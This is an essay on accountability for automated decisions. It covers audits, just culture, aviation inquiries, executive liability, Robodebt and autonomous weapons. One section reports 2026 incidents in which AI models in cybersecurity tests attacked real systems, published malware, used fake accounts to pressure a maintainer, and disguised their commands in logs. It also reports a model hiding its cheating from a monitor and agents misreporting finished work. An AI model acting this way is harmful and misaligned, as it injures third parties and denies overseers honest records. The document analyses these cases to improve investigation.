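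An internal audit can correct a system without making the organisation answer to anyone outside it. New York's law gives the public information but no way to demand a response. Canada's directive comes closest to the definition, because the Treasury Board, which is outside the department, can obtain evidence and impose consequences. However, the Board is part of the same government as the departments it judges, and claimants can challenge only the decision in their own case, not the assessment that allowed the system to be used.

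*Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving the public that second kind of challenge. People would have the right to go to court, see the organisation's documents, and contest both the documents and the forum's judgement of them. A claimants' group could then argue that the benefits agency should have foreseen the trouble with gifts, without first proving exactly how the system decided any one claim.

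Winning that argument still wouldn't get the claimant paid. The audit of 4,000 eligible people identified 80 whom the system had wrongly refused. The auditor estimates that the system also wrongly refused about 920 people outside the sample, but doesn't know who they are. To find them, the agency would have to search all its refusals for claims in which the system counted a payment from a relative as income, then decide those claims again. If the auditor or a regulator could order that search, the claimant might receive the missing money without appealing.

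## Does investigating failures without blame provide accountability?

An audit can show that the benefits agency's system wrongly refuses people born abroad three times as often as others. To find out why, the agency needs its staff to describe what they did and noticed. An engineer may remember labelling every large payment as income, and an overseer may have signed ten refusals that looked wrong. Both may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for speaking up. Safety specialists in aviation and medicine try to solve this problem with a just culture, a policy that protects people from punishment for honest mistakes so that they report them.

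### What a just culture still punishes

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason argued that most errors by front-line staff grow out of conditions that other people created, such as bad design or understaffing. Punishing the last person to touch the work leaves those conditions in place and teaches everyone else to hide their mistakes. But Reason rejected a complete amnesty, because staff would lose faith in an employer that tolerated dangerous colleagues. He recommended, as one test, asking whether someone with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blame is probably misplaced.

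David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, brought the idea to hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). The version he later taught distinguishes three kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Example at the benefits agency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: a slip the person didn't intend | An overseer means to click "pay" and clicks "refuse". | Console the overseer and redesign the screen |
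| At-risk behaviour: a habit whose danger the person doesn't see or thinks is justified | An overseer stops opening bank statements, as everyone in the office does to get through 400 claims a day. | Coach the overseer and cut the workload |
| Recklessness: consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk | An overseer learns that a software update is refusing many eligible people, and keeps signing in order to leave early. | Discipline the overseer |

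The response to an error depends on the person's conduct, not on the damage the error causes. An overseer who clicks the wrong button is treated the same whether the mistake delays a claimant's payment by a day or leads to the claimant's eviction.

A risky habit is often hard to tell from recklessness because the difference lies in what the person was thinking. People also judge a risk as more obvious once they know that it led to harm. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line therefore matters more than where they draw it. If the manager who set the target of 400 claims also decides whether skipping bank statements was reckless, the overseers have little reason to trust the policy.

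### How aviation keeps safety inquiries apart from trials

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN agency ICAO maintains, sets the rules for investigating air accidents:

1. The country where the accident happened opens an investigation, and its investigators take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders.
2. They investigate only to prevent future accidents. Apportioning blame or liability is not their job.
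3. Cockpit recordings and witness statements stay out of other proceedings unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations.
4. The investigators publish their findings and recommendations, within a year if possible.
5. A country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

Police and prosecutors can still run their own inquiry with their own evidence, so this arrangement protects the safety investigation more than the people involved. Arizona prosecutors, for example, were free to charge the operator of Uber's test car regardless of what the NTSB concluded.

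Confidential reporting covers mistakes that have not yet caused an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The FAA, which regulates aviation, waives its penalty for breaking a rule if the pilot did not do so deliberately and reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

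### Does it work?

In 2001 a Danish law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment if they reported. In the first year Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, almost certainly because controllers had previously left most such incidents unreported. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment may not explain the whole increase.

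More reports are useful only if they lead to fewer deaths. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculate in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Investigators' recommendations contributed to that, but so did more reliable engines, flight simulators and instruments that warn pilots of high ground. Nobody knows how safe flying would have become if investigators had tried to assign blame.

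Hospitals copied the reporting systems with less success. Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues (2007) reviewed the notes of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital and found that its reporting system had picked up only about 5% of the incidents that harmed patients. By the late 2010s the English health service was collecting around two million incident reports a year, far more than anyone could investigate properly. Many staff also doubt that they are safe from blame. When a large 2018 survey asked American hospital staff whether mistakes are held against people, fewer than half of the answers indicated that they are not. Staff have some reason for doubt. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017 and reported it herself. The patient died, and in 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide.

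### What carries over to AI?

A report about an AI system can be more useful than a report about a person, because the same fault recurs wherever the same software runs. In the earlier example, overseers correctly disagree with the system on 276 wrongly decided gift claims a year, or 23 a month, and one report is enough for the agency to search for every similar claim. If fear of blame leaves each disagreement with only a 1% chance of being reported, the agency has about a 21% chance of learning of the fault in the first month. If protection from blame raises the chance of each report to 20%, the agency's chance rises to over 99%.

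But the fault also keeps causing harm until somebody acts. This has happened in aviation too, where the same flight-control software helped bring down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft within five months, killing 346 people. After the first crash, American regulators warned pilots about the problem but let the planes keep flying.

When an AI agent acts alone, there may be no operator to protect from blame, but engineers, testers and managers could still lose their jobs, so the case for protecting them remains. Penalties can also lead a model to conceal information, much as fear of punishment can lead people to do so. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. Developers who penalise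 a model for what it discloses may therefore lose the evidence they need to investigate it.

Investigators can rerun an AI model only if they have its records, which the developer usually holds. After a plane crash, by contrast, investigators can take the flight recorder without the airline's consent.

### Two investigations from 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests.

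Anthropic investigated incidents involving its own Claude models, which had been trying to retrieve hidden data from fictional companies. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had noticed anything.

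Anthropic published its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a week after it began looking into them. The report invokes a "blameless postmortem culture" and treats the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as intended. According to the report, the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated, and the newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

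In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thought that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly and disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran the model from points within the incident and made the evidence clearer, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop looked like luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on its models' own statements to make strong claims about what they believed. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is similar to the effect of confidentiality on pilots.

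Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but its first account had presented its models too favourably, and nobody else had the transcripts needed to challenge it. The prospect of outside review seems to have helped. While collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic never found a single root cause, but it has added tests for this behaviour, tightened its monitoring and set security requirements for the outside firms that run such tests.

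UK AISI was investigating a test it had run on other organisations' models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

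The report is a good example of an organisation giving a frank account of its own decisions without naming or blaming any employee. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the task seemed impossible by permitted means. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider the risks as models improved. AISI notified GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and worked with it to inform the affected users. It has since restricted internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring.

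In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published AISI's simulated reruns of the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every run they sampled, although it usually said the attack would harm a real person when asked separately. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

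Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day. A few researchers at each organisation had read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR for a third review. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case they might behave worse outside a test. The public might have heard only one of these explanations if only one organisation had investigated.

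Both organisations explained themselves in detail, as Bovens's definition requires. AISI is part of a government department, so it answers to ministers and Parliament. Anthropic's main questioner is METR, which was there by agreement and can't impose consequences. A blameless review inside a company protects engineers from blame by their managers. When the company itself is under review, the word "blameless" can suggest that outsiders shouldn't judge it either, but nothing in just culture supports that.

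### Who should investigate?

A company can limit what an investigator it invites may examine and publish, as OpenAI did after about 700 of its AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the company's own inquiry or its planned fixes. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

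METR also says it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB does not need an invitation, since it chooses what to examine and can legally compel people to hand over evidence.

Redactions can also leave readers unable to check a conclusion. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the pace of research rather than an incident. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers know this only because METR had secured the right to tell them.

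Several people have proposed something closer to the aviation system:

- *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, criticises existing reporting schemes for relying mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.
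- METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, The Decoder reports. Ideally independent researchers would do this work, or at least review it.
- A newsletter writer, mhsu2112, suggests starting with common reporting practices. Regulators in each industry could then expect NTSB-style reviews of serious incidents, and permanent investigation bodies might follow.

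Better logs will not help if an agent can alter them. In the OpenAI incident, METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR has since argued for protecting the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

These proposals also need a rule about immunity. Companies may stop looking for faults if their findings can be used against them in court, as Ramakrishnan warned. But an AI company that could escape every penalty by reporting promptly would have less reason to prevent harm. The American rules for pilots suggest a compromise in which regulators would waive fines for near misses that a company reports quickly, but not for harm, recklessness or a fault it has reported before and failed to fix. Victims could still sue using evidence they obtained separately.

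### Paying victims without finding fault

Victims may be more willing to cooperate with a no-blame inquiry if their compensation doesn't depend on its findings. Since 1974 New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries through a public scheme funded by levies and taxes. It pays for treatment and rehabilitation, and usually replaces 80% of lost earnings. In return, injured people give up the right to sue for compensation, though they can still seek exemplary damages for outrageous conduct.

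To receive compensation before 2005, patients injured by medical care often had to prove that someone had made an error. They now need to show only that treatment caused the injury and that the injury wasn't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. A separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, hears complaints about how doctors and hospitals behaved and can refer serious cases for discipline. Patients can therefore receive money from one body and seek an explanation through another.

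In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021), Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argue that medical AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation. Suppose a diagnostic system advises a doctor that a tumour is harmless, the doctor reasonably agrees, and the patient loses a year of treatment. If the hospital and the developer also took reasonable care, the patient would lose a negligence case but could still be paid under a no-fault scheme.

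The patient would still have to show that the delay made the illness worse, which can be the hardest part of a cancer case. A fund that charged every developer the same levy would give no developer a reason to make its system safer, so levies would have to rise with the harm each system causes. A scheme like New Zealand's covers injuries, so it would not repay a claimant who lost benefits.

### When victims want someone to answer

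Money and safety recommendations may not satisfy someone who feels wronged. In *Why do people sue doctors?* (1994), Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action. They wanted compensation, but they also wanted an explanation, protection for future patients, and staff or the hospital to account for what they had done. Marie Bismark and colleagues (2006) studied injured patients who had complained to New Zealand's commissioner, and found that more of them wanted changes or a better explanation than wanted someone disciplined. These patients had chosen to complain, in a country where they could not sue for compensation. Some victims want punishment, as Danaher's retribution gap implies, and a just culture will disappoint them unless somebody was reckless.

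Dekker replies that people can be held accountable without being punished. Accountability can be forward-looking, which means working out who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it. The person involved in the failure tells the full story, faces those it harmed and helps prevent it from happening again. Dekker thinks this is more demanding than dismissal, because someone who has been sacked no longer has to explain anything.

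Some evidence suggests that employers benefit from investigating failures without blame. A 2019 study that Dekker co-wrote estimated that Mersey Care, an English mental health trust, gained about £2.5 million by adopting this approach. But the study covers only one trust and has no comparison group, and an employer's savings don't show that patients felt anyone had answered to them.

Forward-looking accountability also needs somebody to check that the promised changes happen. At the benefits agency, the engineer who labelled large payments as income could explain the mistake to the claimant without risking dismissal. The agency could then promise to pay everyone it had wrongly refused for the same reason by a set deadline. If it missed that deadline, a regulator would need the power to fine it, even though nobody had been punished for the original error.

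## Can one person answer for a whole system instead of each decision?

A regulator that fines the benefits agency for missing its deadline holds the organisation to account, but claimants and members of parliament may want an identifiable person to answer for the refusals. The agency could make a director accountable for the AI system and its rules, without having a human decide each claim. This would take much less work than human decisions. Deciding 100,000 claims a year at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours, while a director who read 100 randomly chosen refusals a month at the same pace would need 600 hours a year.

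Suppose the system refuses 20,000 claims a year, and in 300 of them it wrongly counts a gift as income. After three months of reading, the director would have an 83% chance of having seen at least three of those 300 refusals, which might be enough to reveal the fault. But the director would have only a 6% chance of reading a particular claimant's refusal that year. The director could explain the agency's rules to that claimant, but would probably never have considered the claim.

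### Setting the rules in advance

Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux defend a version of this arrangement in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They have in mind AI agents that take so many small actions that approving each one would defeat the purpose of using them. In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour, drafting replies and accepting or declining meetings. She oversees it in three phases:

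1. **Specifying:** she writes down what the agent should achieve, what it may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules run out, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She can try out a draft on simulated emails.
2. **Running:** the agent works within these instructions without asking for approval, unless one of the conditions for handing back arises.
3. **Inspecting:** she looks for patterns in what the agent did and revises the instructions.

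The agent's actions need to be inspected together because each one can look reasonable by itself. The agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a clash with an earlier booking. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group had never written down that students matter, and she notices the omission only when she sees the pattern.

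The proposal builds on a theory called meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A self-driving car, for example, might brake for every pedestrian and still fail to track its driver's broader plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

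The benefits agency could test for tracking by changing its rule on gifts and rerunning old claims. If the system refused the same people again, it would not be tracking the rule. Tracing would fail if the director did not understand how the system identifies income, whatever their job title.

Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux distinguish four types of failure, which help to settle who should answer.

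| Failure | Example at the benefits agency | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The director's rules don't mention gifts. | The director |
| Translation | The rules exclude gifts from income, but the software has no way to represent the exception. | The developer |
| Compliance | The software contains the exception, but the system sometimes ignores it. | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the wrong refusals. | The director, if they didn't look; the developer, if the system kept no usable records |

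If none of these failures occurs and someone is harmed anyway, the director still owes an answer under Kiener's theory of strict moral answerability.

The account is less complete for organisations because it covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not cases where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. At the agency, legislators define income, managers set targets and a contractor writes the software, so the director would be answering for rules that other people partly wrote.

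Critics could also say that written instructions and inspection reports create an illusion of control. Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux reply that their approach makes a pretence of control easier to recognise. Real instructions include reasons instead of a checklist, inspection means looking for patterns across many actions, and the person remains answerable even if the paperwork is in order. They concede that none of this prevents a pretence. A forum could learn more by asking what the director changed after the last inspection and whether the system's refusals then changed.

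They accept that, on their view, organisations should postpone using AI agents for high-risk work if the agents can't reliably follow such instructions or keep records that people can inspect. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

### Signing a "blank check"

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) replies to Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly take the blame if an autonomous weapon killed surrendering soldiers. Champagne and Tonkens agree that it would be unfair to blame the programmers and pointless to blame the machine, but they think Sparrow overlooked the possibility that someone might accept the blame in advance.

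Champagne and Tonkens propose that a president or general agree, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame or praise for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the person accepts it without knowing what the weapons will do. They compare it to the responsibility of a ship's captain, who answers for the officers' conduct as part of the job. They acknowledge that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, but argue that free and informed consent makes it fair. They also expect leaders who face punishment to check the weapons carefully. In their view, a military should not deploy the weapons if nobody is willing to accept responsibility for them.

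Consent can create some obligations without fault. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend doesn't, and a leader could agree to resign or pay compensation. It is harder to see how consent could make someone deserve punishment. If an innocent person volunteered to serve a murderer's sentence, a court would refuse. Champagne and Tonkens answer that blame need not depend on having caused the harm. But a leader who deploys a weapon without finding out what it might do is already at fault for that, so blaming them doesn't require their prior consent.

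Accepting responsibility for a system without understanding it also does not ensure that anyone can explain its decisions. A director who signed for the benefits system on those terms could tell a tribunal, "I take full responsibility," but be unable to explain the decision. The tribunal could sanction the director, but the claimant would still not know why the system counted a gift as income.

Signing is more than a formality if the threat of a sanction makes the director investigate first. That depends on how likely the sanction is. Suppose the director will receive a £100,000 bonus for launching on time and faces a 2% chance of an £80,000 fine for launching without proper tests. The expected fine is only £1,600, so the director has little financial reason to delay.

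### Executives who already sign

British banks have worked under a similar arrangement, the senior managers regime, since 2016, and it now covers most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally passed a stricter version that would have required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but repealed it before it took effect.

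A case at the bank TSB closely resembles the benefits agency's situation. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of its 5.2 million customers then had trouble using them. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB properly checked the supplier's ability to do the work. Regulators faulted how he had supervised the people responsible for the system, although he had not made the individual errors that locked customers out.

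British regulators have fined only a handful of senior managers under the regime. In one of the best-known cases, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which had nothing to do with supervising a system. There may be few fines because the regime has made managers more careful, or because regulators find it hard to prove what reasonable steps would have been.

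In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They are vouching for a system that processes millions of transactions they never see. An officer who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years.

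Prosecutors have seldom used this power, partly because they must prove what the officer knew. The first chief executive they tried under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs testified against him, but he said his subordinates had hidden the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Another part of the Act comes closer to a blank check. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission can make the chief executive return bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if the chief executive did nothing wrong. It used this rule against Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of taking part in the company's fraud. He agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million. Making him return money is easier to justify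 than imprisoning him would be, since the false accounts may have inflated his pay.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility for a system among several people. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer that signs must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. For example, a head of product might manage a risk day to day, a chief risk officer might monitor how well it is managed, an internal auditor might check the work of both, and a board committee might oversee all three. Each needs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

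This division means that the person who wants to launch a product isn't the only one judging its safety. But if a model causes harm, each of the four can say that another was responsible. The code doesn't create personal penalties for them, and fines under the AI Act fall on the company. The Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge the arrangement by.

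### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of making senior people formally accountable for an automated system when nobody investigates individual cases. The software was simple and worked as officials had designed it to, so nobody could blame an unpredictable machine.

Welfare recipients in Australia report their earnings every fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme compared each report with one twenty-sixth of the person's annual income and treated any shortfall as unreported earnings unless the person proved otherwise.

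Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the 13 fortnights they spend on benefits. Their income would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and demand A$5,850, even though the person owed nothing.

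Before Robodebt, officials used income averaging as a last resort. A compliance officer would normally first seek information from the person and from others, such as employers. Robodebt dropped that search and left people to find evidence themselves, sometimes from years earlier. Compliance officers had been useful because they looked for facts, and making a minister or department head accountable for the scheme did not replace that work.

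About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age. Between 2016 and 2019 the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, Canberra Daily reports. The welfare agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

The government stopped the practice after its chief legal adviser found in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. It cancelled the debts and repaid the money. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" when it reported in July 2023. Albanese, as prime minister, quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

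### Who answered for it?

The commission found that officials had known of the legal problem from the beginning. Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 a briefing told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the next month mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The commission concluded that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not make an "obvious inquiry".

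The National Anti-Corruption Commission took a more sympathetic view in March 2026 and cleared Morrison of corruption. Ministers treated the department heads' sign-off on a proposal as a warranty that officials had resolved any problems. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mainly from summaries. If Morrison had asked why the law no longer needed to change, officials would probably have told him that they now understood how the scheme complied. The commission noted that a minister answers to Parliament for a department's decisions even when not personally at fault.

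Abarca paid a fine for accepting a supplier's assurance, while Morrison faced no formal penalty for accepting one from his officials, mainly because the two cases were judged by different tests. The banking regulator asked whether Abarca had taken reasonable steps. The anti-corruption commission looked for dishonesty or bad faith, and a minister can fail to take reasonable steps without either.

Morrison could have asked for evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, even if the anti-corruption commission is right that a question would have got him only a reassuring answer. Officials could have applied averaging to 500 old cases in which they already had people's payslips, and counted the false debts. This would have shown whether the scheme worked, though not whether it was legal. A director of the benefits agency could similarly ask for test results instead of a signed assurance.

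Officials faced more consequences than ministers, but not many. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of these breaches. Campbell's included failing to make sure anyone sought legal advice in 2017. Neither could be sanctioned because both had left the public service, but for five years they must disclose the findings if asked when seeking government work. Four serving public servants received sanctions ranging from reprimands to demotions.

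The anti-corruption commission found that two other officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson misled the ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and wrongly concluded that it was lawful. The commission referred neither official to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to it could not be used in a criminal trial. As in a no-blame accident inquiry, rules that help investigators get an explanation can make punishment harder.

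### Distance, luck and scapegoats

A leader can fairly answer for whether bad news has a way to reach them, though not for every fact that someone hid. Morrison's case gives some support to the objection that leaders are too far from the facts to answer for a whole system, since officials had misdescribed the scheme before it reached him. But leaders also influence what they are told. The Australian Public Service Commission found that Campbell had allowed a culture that kept her department from properly considering problems with the scheme, and that front-line staff had raised concerns without being heard. It rejected the excuse "but I wasn't told", while accepting that a department head can't know everything.

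Luck is a harder problem for the blank check. Suppose two directors test their systems equally carefully, and then a change in the job market sends one of them thousands of unusual claims that the system gets wrong. Champagne and Tonkens would punish only that director. They see this as a risk the director chose to take. A test of reasonable steps would excuse both directors, but luck would still matter, because regulators are much more likely to investigate the one whose system failed. Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux admit that luck also affects whether someone's instructions cover the cases that arise.

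A third worry is that an organisation could let its leader take the blame and change nothing else. After Robodebt, the Greens complained of the opposite, saying that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). But blaming one person for everything would have been inaccurate. SBS reports that the public service's investigation found a chain of individual failures, for which no one person was wholly to blame. If Morrison had agreed in advance to take all the blame, investigators might have had less reason to discover what Withnell and Wilson did. The person at the top should therefore answer in addition to the people below.

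Leaders must also remain open to sanctions after they leave. Eleven years passed between the Cabinet committee's approval of Robodebt and the anti-corruption findings, and by 2024 the public service could no longer sanction the most senior officials involved. Jenkins had also left CSK Auto before the American regulator sued him, but the law still allowed the regulator to recover his bonuses. Similarly, the benefits agency could reserve the right for several years to reclaim part of its director's pay if an inquiry finds that they approved the system without proper tests.

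## Is a decision to kill different?

A benefits agency can correct a wrong refusal on appeal, but if an autonomous weapon mistakes a minibus for an armoured vehicle and kills the family inside, nobody can reverse the decision, and the people most entitled to an explanation are dead. A human decision beforehand therefore seems to matter more in war than in a benefits office. But soldiers decide under fear and exhaustion, and courts rarely examine their mistakes, so a human decision-maker may also provide less accountability in war than almost anywhere else.

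Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to destroy armoured vehicles in a ten-kilometre square. The drone chooses its own targets. It attacks a minibus and kills eight civilians.

### Who can answer in law?

A post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses a vehicle whose automatic defences malfunction and fire into a crowd. The system fired because an officer switched it on, so the officer's part in the deaths is easy to establish. It may be easier to prove than an officer's influence over a human subordinate.

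Proving a guilty mind is harder. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can convict someone of attacking civilians only if they intentionally directed the attack at civilians, and this officer meant to attack armoured vehicles. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that contributing to an attack is not enough to make a commander or a programmer criminally liable.

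The officer may still have known the risk. If the drone misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 500 and 200 drive through the square, it has a 33% chance of attacking at least one. An officer who knows this and launches anyway may be reckless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC's definition is narrower. If the drone misidentifies only one in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.2%. The officer could reasonably accept that risk, so if the drone does attack a civilian vehicle, nobody has been even reckless.

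Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the ICC's statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, that those forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine covers the general if the officer deliberately sent the drone to attack civilians and the general ignored reports of it. It doesn't cover the minibus case, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone can't form a criminal intention. Even if the law treated the drone as a subordinate, the general would have had no warning of its first mistake. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) adds the problem of many hands, since developers and operators share in the decision.

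The state is the easiest party to identify. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and owes compensation if they break the laws of war, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But on a common reading, an army that took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake has broken no rule, so the state owes no compensation. Victims also struggle to find a court that will hear their claims, because foreign states are generally immune from suit in national courts and the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states.

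Even a successful claim may not lead to an admission of responsibility. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal responsibility.

### Stretching criminal law, or paying without it

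The law professor Neha Jain (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, looks for answers in existing criminal doctrines. One is innocent agency, under which someone who tricks a child into delivering poison is guilty as if they had delivered it themselves. A programmer who secretly set the drone to attack refugees could be guilty in the same way. The doctrine doesn't cover the minibus case, because nobody planned a crime.

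Jain also considers liability for recklessness or negligence, and adapting command responsibility to people who supervise weapons. The officer who accepted a 33% risk could be liable for recklessness. A commander who kept using the drone after reports of misidentified vehicles could be guilty of failing to supervise it, which is a more accurate charge than murder. But the officer who reasonably accepted a 0.2% risk would not be liable under any of these doctrines, unless the law punishes people who did nothing wrong.

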